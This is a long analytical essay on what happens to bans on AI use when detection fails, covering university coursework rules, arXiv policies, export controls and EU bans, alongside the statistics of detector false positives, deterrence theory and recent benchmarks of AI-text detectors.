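# What happens to bans on AI when their enforcement technology fails

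## What makes an AI rule unenforceable, and what can replace a ban?

Schools, publishers, legislatures and export-control agencies have all written rules that forbid some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). For many of these rules, nobody can reliably tell when a person has broken them. Some rule-makers have since permitted what they had banned. Others kept the ban or narrowed it to places where they can watch people, and a few restored a ban they had lifted once checking improved.

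In September 2025 Australia's national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), published guidance on assessing students who can have a chatbot do their coursework. The guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), says that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible" for now and gives universities three options. They can permit AI within set limits, though the guidance warns that allowing any use usually means allowing it for the whole task. They can design tasks in which AI use has no bearing on what the student must demonstrate. Or they can supervise students directly. TEQSA offered these options as advice and had no ban of its own to lift.

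### Terms

A prohibition forbids a use, release or possession of AI outright. An accommodation permits what a prohibition had forbidden, usually with conditions such as disclosure, labels or limits. Enforcement technology is any technical way of finding out whether someone broke the rule, such as a text detector, a watermark reader or a tool that checks a chip's location.

Verification means checking a claim of compliance against evidence other than the word of the party being checked, and that evidence need not be technical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could police a treaty on large-scale AI development, using whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as well as devices attached to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that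 physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. A rule may therefore still be checkable even if the detector built to enforce it is useless.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking that a party's declaration is true from checking that it is complete. The distinction applies well beyond treaties. For example, a university can question a student about AI use they declared, but it has far less information to work with when a student declared nothing.

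Specialists in computing hardware use "enforcement" more narrowly, to mean measures that constrain or penalise a violator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, separates enforcement from monitoring and verification. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems already in use. It defines monitoring as producing evidence and verification as providing assurance that the evidence is trustworthy. Under these definitions, a detector's score is only evidence, and an institution still needs grounds for trusting it.

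### Four things a rule may need to check

An AI rule can apply to an artefact, a person's conduct, possession of a model or activity in hardware, and each leaves different traces.

To check an artefact, someone has to determine whether AI made the text or image. The file may show this if the developer added a mark. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt in August 2026, described the method for text: a language model picks each next word by weighted chance, and its developer can adjust the weights slightly to favour certain words. Software configured with the details of that adjustment can then look for its effect in the text. Anthropic had just explained how it watermarks the text its Claude models write, and Google appeared to be doing something similar with Gemini. The European Union (EU) now requires marking of this general kind. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes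 that a grace period for generative systems on the EU market before August ended on 2 December 2026. Their providers must now mark output in a machine-readable format. If the developer adds no mark, the checker has to rely on style, or on blunders such as a citation to a paper that does not exist.

Whether a student broke the rule is a separate question, because permitted and forbidden uses of AI can produce the same paragraph. A student who takes only an outline from a chatbot may leave no trace of it in the text. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* on AI covers drafts and notes, file metadata, the student's earlier work and an oral examination on the content, all of which are indirect evidence. An oral examination shows what the student understands on the day, so the OIA advises examiners to allow for the time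 that has passed since the student wrote the piece.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A regulator can see when someone publishes the weights but has no means of finding out who downloaded them. Holding a copy is not visible, because the copy is identical to the original and sits on a disk like any other file.

Training a large model takes chips, electricity and time, which are much harder to hide. Ansari describes computing power as detectable, excludable (a government can restrict access to advanced chips) and quantifiable, unlike data, algorithms and trained models. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip-hours. Power meters record electricity use, which was about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for the language model BLOOM, and infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone is not enough to tell AI training from a climate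 simulation. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

What a rule forbids also determines when anyone can check compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 127 AI prohibitions in jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An evaluator can test a model for a forbidden capability before its release, but a forbidden use can be detected only after it has happened.

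### Ways for enforcement to fail

People call a rule unenforceable for different reasons, but the word fits best where nobody can check compliance, as with a ban on asking a chatbot for ideas at home. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) formalizes this limit with a mathematical test of whether regulators could, even in principle, enforce a rule on AI providers without admitting violators or shutting out firms that comply. If a rule fails the test, a regulator can look for a checkable substitute, or knowingly adopt a more conservative rule.

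Other rules are easy to check in a single case but hard to check at scale. In May 2026, arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced that it would ban authors for a year over faults such as invented references. Anyone can look up a reference, but research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could police the rule across all its submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the figure of two years earlier. More staff or better software would help here, though not with chatbots used at home.

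An institution may also believe it has found a violation but be unable to prove it. Contract economists have long distinguished between what both parties can observe and what either could prove in court. In British university cases, the OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show that misconduct is more likely than not.

A professor at Adelphi University reported a student after the detector Turnitin gave an essay an AI score of 100%. The student denied using AI and supplied results from two other detectors that pointed to a human author. In January 2026 the New York judge Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the university's finding against the student. The professor had since sent an email that weakened the accusation, the university had ignored the student's detector results and denied the student an adviser, and the same official had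 decided both the case and the appeal. Marber faulted the way Adelphi handled its evidence but did not rule on whether detectors are generally reliable. A university with drafts, an interview record and a proper appeal might have won with the same score.

Finally, authorities may be able to check compliance but choose not to enforce a rule. In May 2025, two days before a set of export controls called the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule while it worked on repeal. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

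The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. It is too new to place in this group, but its breaches are just as easy to see. Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). They could reach nine of the sites from at least two EU countries, and eight of the ten removed clothing from the picture. The only safeguard they found was a checkbox confirming consent. Anyone with a browser could repeat the test, so detection is not the obstacle to enforcement.

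### What a rule-maker can do instead

The easiest response is to keep the ban and not check compliance, which is common. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the prohibitions they catalogued did not say who would notice a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 had no detection mechanism, a higher share than among conditional bans. Their count covers only legal texts, and police or complainants may still catch some violations. An unchecked ban may also guide people who want to follow the rules, but it mainly restricts those people.

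A rule-maker can instead confine the ban to supervised settings. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia planned two "lanes" of coursework for 2026. The ban remains in "assured" tasks, where staff can see a breach because they control who is present and what materials are available. UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* told staff that it would not be possible to prohibit or restrict generative AI in the other tasks.

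A third option is to permit AI use and require people to disclose it. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and other education bodies. Of these, 24 permit AI within limits and four prohibit it by default. Of the 23 that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them. The sample leans heavily towards the United Kingdom and a single researcher did the coding, so these counts cannot be generalised to the whole sector. They also cover only one point in time, so they don't show how many of the permissive policies replaced a ban. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), a comparison of organisations' AI policies, notes that many require staff or students to declare AI use although there is no robust way to confirm the declarations.

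Some rules can be enforced without detecting AI use because they apply however the work was produced. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every author to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out better practice. Boboris gave the rising volume of submissions and the need to improve moderation as the reasons. arXiv still lets authors use AI as a tool, and it can enforce the cap by counting each author's submissions, without judging how they were written. However, the cap also restricts prolific authors who never use AI. TEQSA's option of setting tasks in which AI use makes no difference applies the same idea.

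Regulators who control supply can check a smaller number of sellers instead of millions of users. The EU's ban on nudification systems covers their use, but it also forbids placing them on the market, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, TEQSA had earlier used legislation and the courts in this way against firms that write students' essays for money. This approach suits a market with a few visible sellers, but it suits general-purpose chatbots badly because the product that writes a forbidden essay also has many lawful uses.

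The last response is to punish only the harm that results, as arXiv does with its one-year suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gives the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026), so an author who uses a chatbot and checks every reference does not risk suspension. This threshold seems sensible for false citations, since a correction can repair most of the damage. The approach works much less well for intimate deepfakes or dangerous models, where the harm may be permanent by the time anyone can prove it.

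### When failed detection is the cause

Suppose a university bans chatbots, finds that its detector does not work, and then permits them. The order of events suggests that the detector's failure caused the retreat, but does not prove it. Failed detection caused the retreat only if the failure came first, the rule-maker cited it, and no other cause explains the change equally well. The usual alternatives are industry pressure, the benefits of the technology, free speech and cost. Cost needs to be separated from failed detection, because an institution that drops a ban rather than pay for a working check has retreated over money.

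The reasons rule-makers give for abandoning a rule are useful but far from conclusive evidence of why they did so. An official who gives in to lobbying may claim the rule could not be enforced because that sounds more respectable, while one who really cannot enforce a rule may keep quiet to avoid inviting violations. Still, when none of the stated reasons concerns detection, the case for blaming failed detection is weak. The Trump administration said that the Diffusion Rule would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, so judging by the stated reasons, its repeal does not count as a retreat caused by failed detection.

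The Australian guidance is better evidence that the failure of detection led to a change in policy. Two years before it appeared, TEQSA's *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) had described reliable detection as "almost impossible", so the failure came first. Lodge and colleagues cited that failure as the reason universities need other approaches. A serious rival explanation is that they also wanted students to be ready for a world full of AI, and might have favoured allowing more AI use even with a perfect detector.

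A wish to prepare students explains the advice to teach them to use AI, but not the advice that universities secure some tasks by direct supervision and treat AI as available in the others. That boundary follows what staff can check, so failed detection better explains where the guidance would keep a ban. It remains unclear how much AI use universities would have allowed if detection had worked.

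## How reliable must detection be before a rule can rest on it?

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human writing, whether it is reliable enough to enforce a ban on AI-written essays depends largely on how many students break the ban.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. If 20% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI essays and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so 96% of its flags are right. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 180 of the 200 AI essays and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so 65% of its flags are right and the other 35% fall on students who did not use AI.

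This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of AI text that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

PPV = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all essays that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. When cheating is rare, there are so many honest essays that even a small *f* produces many of the flags.

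| Essays that are AI-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 180 | about 1 | over 99% |

The last row assumes that the detector still catches 90% of AI text after its false positive rate falls a hundredfold. This is optimistic, because a stricter setting normally misses more AI text.

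The formula can also give the highest false positive rate a university can tolerate. If the university wants 99% of its flags to be right and the detector catches 90% of AI text, that rate is about 0.23% when 20% of essays are AI-written, and about 0.019% when 2% are.

Universities rarely know the base rate, but they know what share of essays the detector flags. On average, false flags make up at most *f* of all essays, so the PPV is at least 1 − (*f* / flagged share). In the second row the detector flags 2.78% of essays, which gives a floor of 64%, very close to the true figure. This calculation doesn't require the false negative rate, which *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could not estimate because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. The study could check false positives by running detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed.

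Even a detector's false positive rate depends on how its results are interpreted and what the rule forbids. In the admissions study, one detector's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts of academic papers that AI models had refined. Flagging such a text is correct if the rule bans AI polishing, but a false accusation if the rule allows it. The study did not count flags on abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as false positives, since some of the writers may have used AI without saying so. The writing that is certainly human is getting older, so testing detectors on it may be a poor guide to how they perform on the work of today's students.

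### One student, many essays

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

A detector's errors on one student's essays are likely to be correlated, because detectors react to style and a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by non-native speakers of English, and found that detectors relying on word predictability mislabelled most of it as AI.

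Suppose that, because of how students write, a detector falsely flags 0.5% of the essays by nine in ten honest students and 5.5% of those by the tenth. The average is still 1%, but over 40 essays a student in the larger group has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and a student in the smaller group has a 90% chance. About 25% of honest students are falsely flagged at least once, compared with 33% if everyone faced the same 1% rate. The total number of false flags is the same, so more of them fall on the same people, and a disciplinary panel could easily mistake a second flag for confirmation of the first.

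A second detector is a weak check on the first, because detectors can make the same mistakes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, revisits a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, far worse than that of the best commercial detectors today. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most.

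### Choosing a threshold

A detector gives each text a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which a text is flagged. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution start with a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept. It would then adjust each detector's threshold until the false positive rate on relevant human writing is at or below the cap, and compare how much AI text each detector misses at that setting.

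The order matters because raw scores are not comparable. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. For one detector, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university that picked 0.5 because it looks like "more likely than not" would not know what error rate it had chosen.

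A detector that looks good on average can fail under a strict cap on false positives. One commercial product missed no more than 3% of AI passages when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of human passages, but it missed all of them when the cap was 0.5%. It had apparently given some human passages its top score, so any threshold that cleared those passages would clear every AI passage too.

Very strict caps are difficult to verify. When Jabarian and Imas set a cap of 0.01%, three of the four detectors had a false positive rate of 0.05%, or one passage in 1,992. Their sample was too small to test such a cap, since a detector that met it exactly would make one mistake in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 human texts without one false flag. Few tests are large enough to support a university's reliance on the figure in the third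 row of the table above.

A cap on the false-positive rate per essay also protects honest students less than it appears to. Keeping an honest student's risk of being falsely flagged to 1% over 40 essays would require a cap of about 0.025% per essay, and even that would not protect students whose style attracts flags. A university could apply the cap to the group with the highest error rate instead of to all students together, but it would then catch less AI text.

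Jabarian and Imas recommend a conservative cap on false positives for education, partly because it would leave most light AI editing unflagged. Their method also allows a cap on false negatives, for settings where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. They expect detectors and evasion tools to keep changing, so they call for regular public audits, after which institutions can reset their thresholds.

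### Whether the rule deters

Detection need not catch everyone for a ban to work. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. On this view a heavier sanction can make up for weak detection. Later economists added the possibility of error. In the version that Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out, a rule deters a person who is indifferent to risk when

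(chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × sanction > gain from breaking the rule

The subtraction accounts for the risk that honest people are convicted too. Only the extra risk from cheating deters people, so convicting an honest person weakens deterrence just as failing to convict a cheater does.

Suppose a chatbot essay gains a student 10 marks, the penalty for using one is 20 marks, and the university punishes every flag. If the detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 89 percentage points. The expected penalty rises by 0.89 × 20 = 17.8 marks, which is more than the gain, so the rule deters cheating. If students learn to disguise AI text and the detector catches only 21% of it, the expected penalty rises by only 0.20 × 20 = 4 marks, which is less than the gain, so the rule no longer deters cheating.

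The university can restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 50 marks. However, honest students still face a 1% risk of false accusation on each essay, and would now lose more than 50 marks each time instead of 20. Over 40 essays, an honest student's expected loss rises from 8 marks to more than 20, even though that student gains nothing from the evasion that prompted the higher penalty.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) list further costs of error in their encyclopedia article *law, public enforcement of*. Wrongful convictions discourage people from taking part in a useful activity, and lead some to take excessive precautions against a mistaken finding. University students, for example, might choose courses with fewer essays or write less fluently to avoid a flag. When people dislike risk, the chance of error also generally makes a lower sanction the better choice.

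Heavy sanctions may also weaken enforcement. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. A lecturer who expects a flag to end a student's degree might decide not to report it, which would further reduce the chance of punishment.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 48 students in Milan. Each chose whether to take €10 from a stranger, knowing the odds of a €10 fine. When all thieves and no honest players were fined, 29.2% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole, and when half the honest players were fined, 86.5% did. The gap between the two kinds of error was wider in a second experiment with 144 students, where 75.0% stole when thieves could escape and 91.7% when honest players could be fined. The results support the claim that false convictions weaken deterrence, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to essays.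 The fine only equalled the gain, so any error made theft profitable, and error rates of 50% are far above those of a good detector.

Rizzolli and Stanca credit the economist Isaac Ehrlich with the objection that a false conviction may strengthen deterrence if onlookers believe the person is guilty. This could also happen in a university, but only while students trust the detector.

The condition also conflicts with the policy cap. To deter as many people as possible with a given sanction, a university would choose the threshold that maximises the catch rate minus the false positive rate. That may mean ten more false accusations per thousand honest essays in exchange for catching eleven more of every thousand AI essays. A cap rules out this trade but deters fewer people. The cap seems the better starting point for a rule that can damage a person's record, since it directly limits the harm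 to innocent people.

### The theoretical limits

How far can better engineering reduce these errors? Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can do well if human and AI writing are too alike. Their result connects two quantities:

- **Total variation distance (TV)** measures how different two sources of text are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.
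- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

The theorem states that, for any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Any threshold picks out a set of texts to flag. By the definition of TV, the probability that AI text falls in that set is at most TV higher than the probability that human text does, so the catch rate cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV. The curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the right-hand side of the formula is the area under the highest curve that this limit allows.

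If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC for a detector is 0.68. To catch 90% of AI text with 1% false positives, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. TV also limits deterrence, because the difference between a guilty and an innocent person's chance of being flagged cannot exceed it. If a university punishes on flags alone, a sanction must be larger than the gain from using AI divided by TV to deter students, which is more than five times the gain at a TV of 0.2.

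Some rules can still be enforced when the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is low. At a TV of 0.2, the theorem allows a detector that catches a fifth of AI texts and never flags a human one. This could happen if a fifth of AI texts contained something no human author would write, such as a chatbot's reply to the student left in the essay. An institution willing to miss most violations could punish those cases safely.

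The pessimistic conclusion that Sadasivan and colleagues drew also assumes that TV falls as models become more advanced. They found that TV fell with model size in small networks trained on artificial data and in estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups. But the trend has not carried over simply to later chatbots. The best detector that Jabarian and Imas tested caught over 99% of passages from four 2025 models with false positives capped at 1%, which is possible only if TV is close to 1 for those texts. A much more capable model can evidently still write in a recognisable way. That may change when someone trains or instructs a model to imitate a particular person, a case the theorem also covers.

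Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the theorem is too pessimistic when a checker has more text. If all the samples come from the same source, small differences add up, and the total variation distance (TV) between a human collection and an AI collection approaches 1. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. A longer text helps for the same reason. Their example is a checker who collects hundreds of posts from a Twitter account to determine whether it belongs to a bot or a person.

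Essays fit this example poorly. A student may write nine essays unaided and use a chatbot for the tenth, and pooling all ten would hide the chatbot's essay. The simplest form of the proof also assumes independent samples, but one student's essays share writing habits and subjects. Neither theorem gives the distance between the writing of a university's students and that of the chatbots they use, which Sadasivan and colleagues call extremely hard to estimate. The theorems also don't establish how a panel should treat a paragraph that a student drafted and a chatbot rewrote.

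Human writing also varies from student to student, and Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that an assessor generally does not know how an individual student writes. A detector that works from a single text and catches a useful share of AI use must therefore wrongly flag some students, at a rate that depends on how much student writing overlaps with AI output. Garland argues that no improvement in detectors can remove this constraint. Collecting more essays could even make matters worse for a student whose natural prose resembles a chatbot's, because each one would add evidence for the wrong conclusion.

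The argument is sound for a detector given only one text, but it doesn't establish how large the overlap is, and if the overlap is tiny, the unavoidable error is tiny too. The argument is also weaker when a university can compare an essay with work the same student wrote under supervision, because that work supplies some of the missing information.

### Why a score is not proof

Plagiarism software can show a panel the earlier text that a student's work matches. Anyone can compare the two passages, and the student can answer with specifics, perhaps that both quote the same source. A chatbot usually composes new text, so there is no original to show. The panel has only the detector's score, so the student has nothing specific to rebut. An invented reference is closer to a plagiarism match because anyone can check whether the source exists.

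The meaning of a detector's score may be unclear. Schnell asks what an instructor should make of "98% AI-generated", which could mean the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI writing. Schnell also distinguishes classifying a text from establishing how someone produced it, and from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A misconduct charge usually needs more than a classification of the text.

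Even a score that is a true probability depends on other people's behaviour. In the examples above, the same flag on the same essay is 96% likely to be right in one class and 65% likely in another, only because more students cheated in the first. On the arithmetic alone, 65% would meet the "more likely than not" standard used in British university cases. But a university that punished students on that basis would be wrong about a third of the time and could not tell which students were innocent.

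Other evidence can make a detector's flag more conclusive. A flag from this detector is 90 times as likely for an AI essay as for a human one, so it raises the odds of AI use from 1 to 49 (a 2% base rate) to nearly 2 to 1. Suppose the student then cannot explain the essay's argument, and that this is ten times as common among students who used AI as among those who did not. The odds rise to about 18 to 1, or 95%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence do not fail for the same reasons. An interview about the content probably satisfies this condition, but a second detector that reacts to the same features of style does not. Garland's recommendation that detection scores should never be the sole evidence in a misconduct case is therefore reasonable even for detectors much better than the one in this example.

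## How well can AI-written text be identified now?

A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, like the one in the examples above, would have been exceptional in 2023. The best commercial detectors now do better, at least on text written entirely by a chatbot.

### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a tool for spotting AI text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". According to StartWebTools' *How Good Are AI Detection Tools*, the tool caught 26% of the AI passages in a set of difficult English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if a fifth of a university's essays were AI-written, 58% of the flagged essays would be human-written.

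*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 tools and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable". In Weixin Liang's experiment, also from 2023, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had AI revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so, as Schnell points out, real AI help made the writing look more human.

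Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words than people do. People writing in a second language also tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, so their work looked machine-made to these detectors. This was a good reason for universities to stop using detectors, as some did in 2023.

### Plain machine writing

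Pangram, the detector that has done best in recent tests, is a neural network trained on human texts and AI-written counterparts. Its maker repeatedly retrained it on the human texts it had mistaken for AI writing. It does not rely on word predictability.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one (RoBERTa). The human passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Only Pangram met a policy cap of 0.5% false positives without missing much more AI text. Even at its best settings, RoBERTa flagged 31% to 78% of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre.

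Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the three commercial products on text from newer chatbots, using the detector versions available in June 2026. Its 495 human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and were all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Epoch AI then had three models write 297 passages from a short prompt and another 297 that each imitated one of the human writers. The detectors caught almost all of the first group. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

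Scientific imitations were the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 25% of them, including almost half of those written by Google's Gemini, and GPTZero missed 24%. These figures count a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate across all imitations to 6%.

Detectors performed similarly on plain AI text in academic peer reviews. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested them on human reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI-written reviews of the same papers. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero identified 95.8% and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.

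*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent of these tests, which used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays. Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, also caught 97% and flagged one human-written text.

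| Test | Human text wrongly flagged: Pangram | GPTZero | Plain AI text missed: Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (threshold of 0.5) | 0% | 0.7% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Desai and colleagues | 0% | not tested | 3% | not tested |

The true rate may be above zero even where this table shows zero. Epoch AI's result of no false flags among 495 passages is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because each author supplied five passages. Desai and colleagues' 9,687 texts lower the limit to about 0.03%, but the researchers excluded texts whose human authorship they doubted, which may make the detectors look more accurate than they are. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used messier material, and Pangram flagged 2 of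 the 20,100 older web pages in its control set, or about one in 10,000.

Most of this writing is not coursework. The closest match to ordinary student work may be the pre-ChatGPT applications in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which Pangram and GPTZero also very rarely mislabeled as "AI".

Desai and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models are getting better or worse at detection. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in 2026. So far, better models have also been better detectors, although Sadasivan and colleagues had predicted that better models would make AI text harder to detect.

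### Non-native writers

*Style as a Confound* tests whether the new detectors still penalise people who write in a second language. It uses the largest dataset on such writers, which comes from Wordvice, a company that edits academic manuscripts. The dataset has 135,389 pairs of documents, each a manuscript by a non-native speaker and the version a native-speaking editor returned. The researchers ran 13 detectors on both versions. The texts from before ChatGPT were written and edited by people, so any flag on them was almost certainly a mistake.

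False positive rates on the unedited manuscripts from that period ranged from 0% to 100% and were highest for detectors that rely on word predictability. Among the other detectors, human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The authors and their arguments had not changed, so these detectors were reacting to style.

One free detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but it can also miss most AI-written text. When Saha and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged none of the human reviews in a calibration set, it caught only about 22% of the AI-written reviews in their harder test.

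All 13 detectors were publicly available research tools, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero was among them, so the results are weak evidence about the products in the table. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) says the May 2026 version of Pangram has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, but gives no separate figure for non-native writers. There is some indirect evidence that the rate is low, because Pangram flagged none of the old reviews from machine-learning conferences, whose reviewers come from all over the world and many of whom presumably write English as a second language.

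The 61.3% figure is still a fair warning about free detectors, which a lecturer may well find first in a web search, but it would be wrong to cite it against the best current ones. A university with many international students should ask its supplier for error rates on those students' writing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram caught only 71% of AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English. A university that teaches in one of those languages cannot assume it will get the catch rates in the table.

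### Why the studies disagree

In May 2026, a few months before Desai and colleagues reported near-perfect results, Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and two colleagues presented a study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In it, they called commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models write a counterpart to each one, and ran the five most popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

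The test results conflict much less when each detector is judged separately. Two of the five detectors did well on the original AI papers, which fits the other tests. The Florida researchers object that these two became much less reliable after trivial changes to the AI text. This is a serious problem if the people under suspicion are trying to hide their use of AI, but it does not show that the detectors often accuse innocent authors.

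A university therefore needs results for the product it uses, and these may not exist. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, describe Turnitin as one of the most widely deployed commercial detectors. Turnitin reports a false positive rate below 1% of documents. None of the four tests in the table included Turnitin, so Pangram's results don't show whether the kind of score at issue in the Adelphi case is reliable.

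Measured accuracy depends almost as much on the choice of texts as on the choice of detector. Pudasaini and colleagues trained detectors on 30 measurable features of language, such as vocabulary and readability, using two public collections of human and AI text. The detectors scored 0.97 on one collection and 0.80 on the other, on a scale that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. They did much worse on unfamiliar subjects or AI models. The features they relied on most also differed between the collections. A detector can apparently learn the peculiarities of a dataset instead of the difference between human and AI writing. This is less of a concern for Pangram, which has done well on several unrelated collections.

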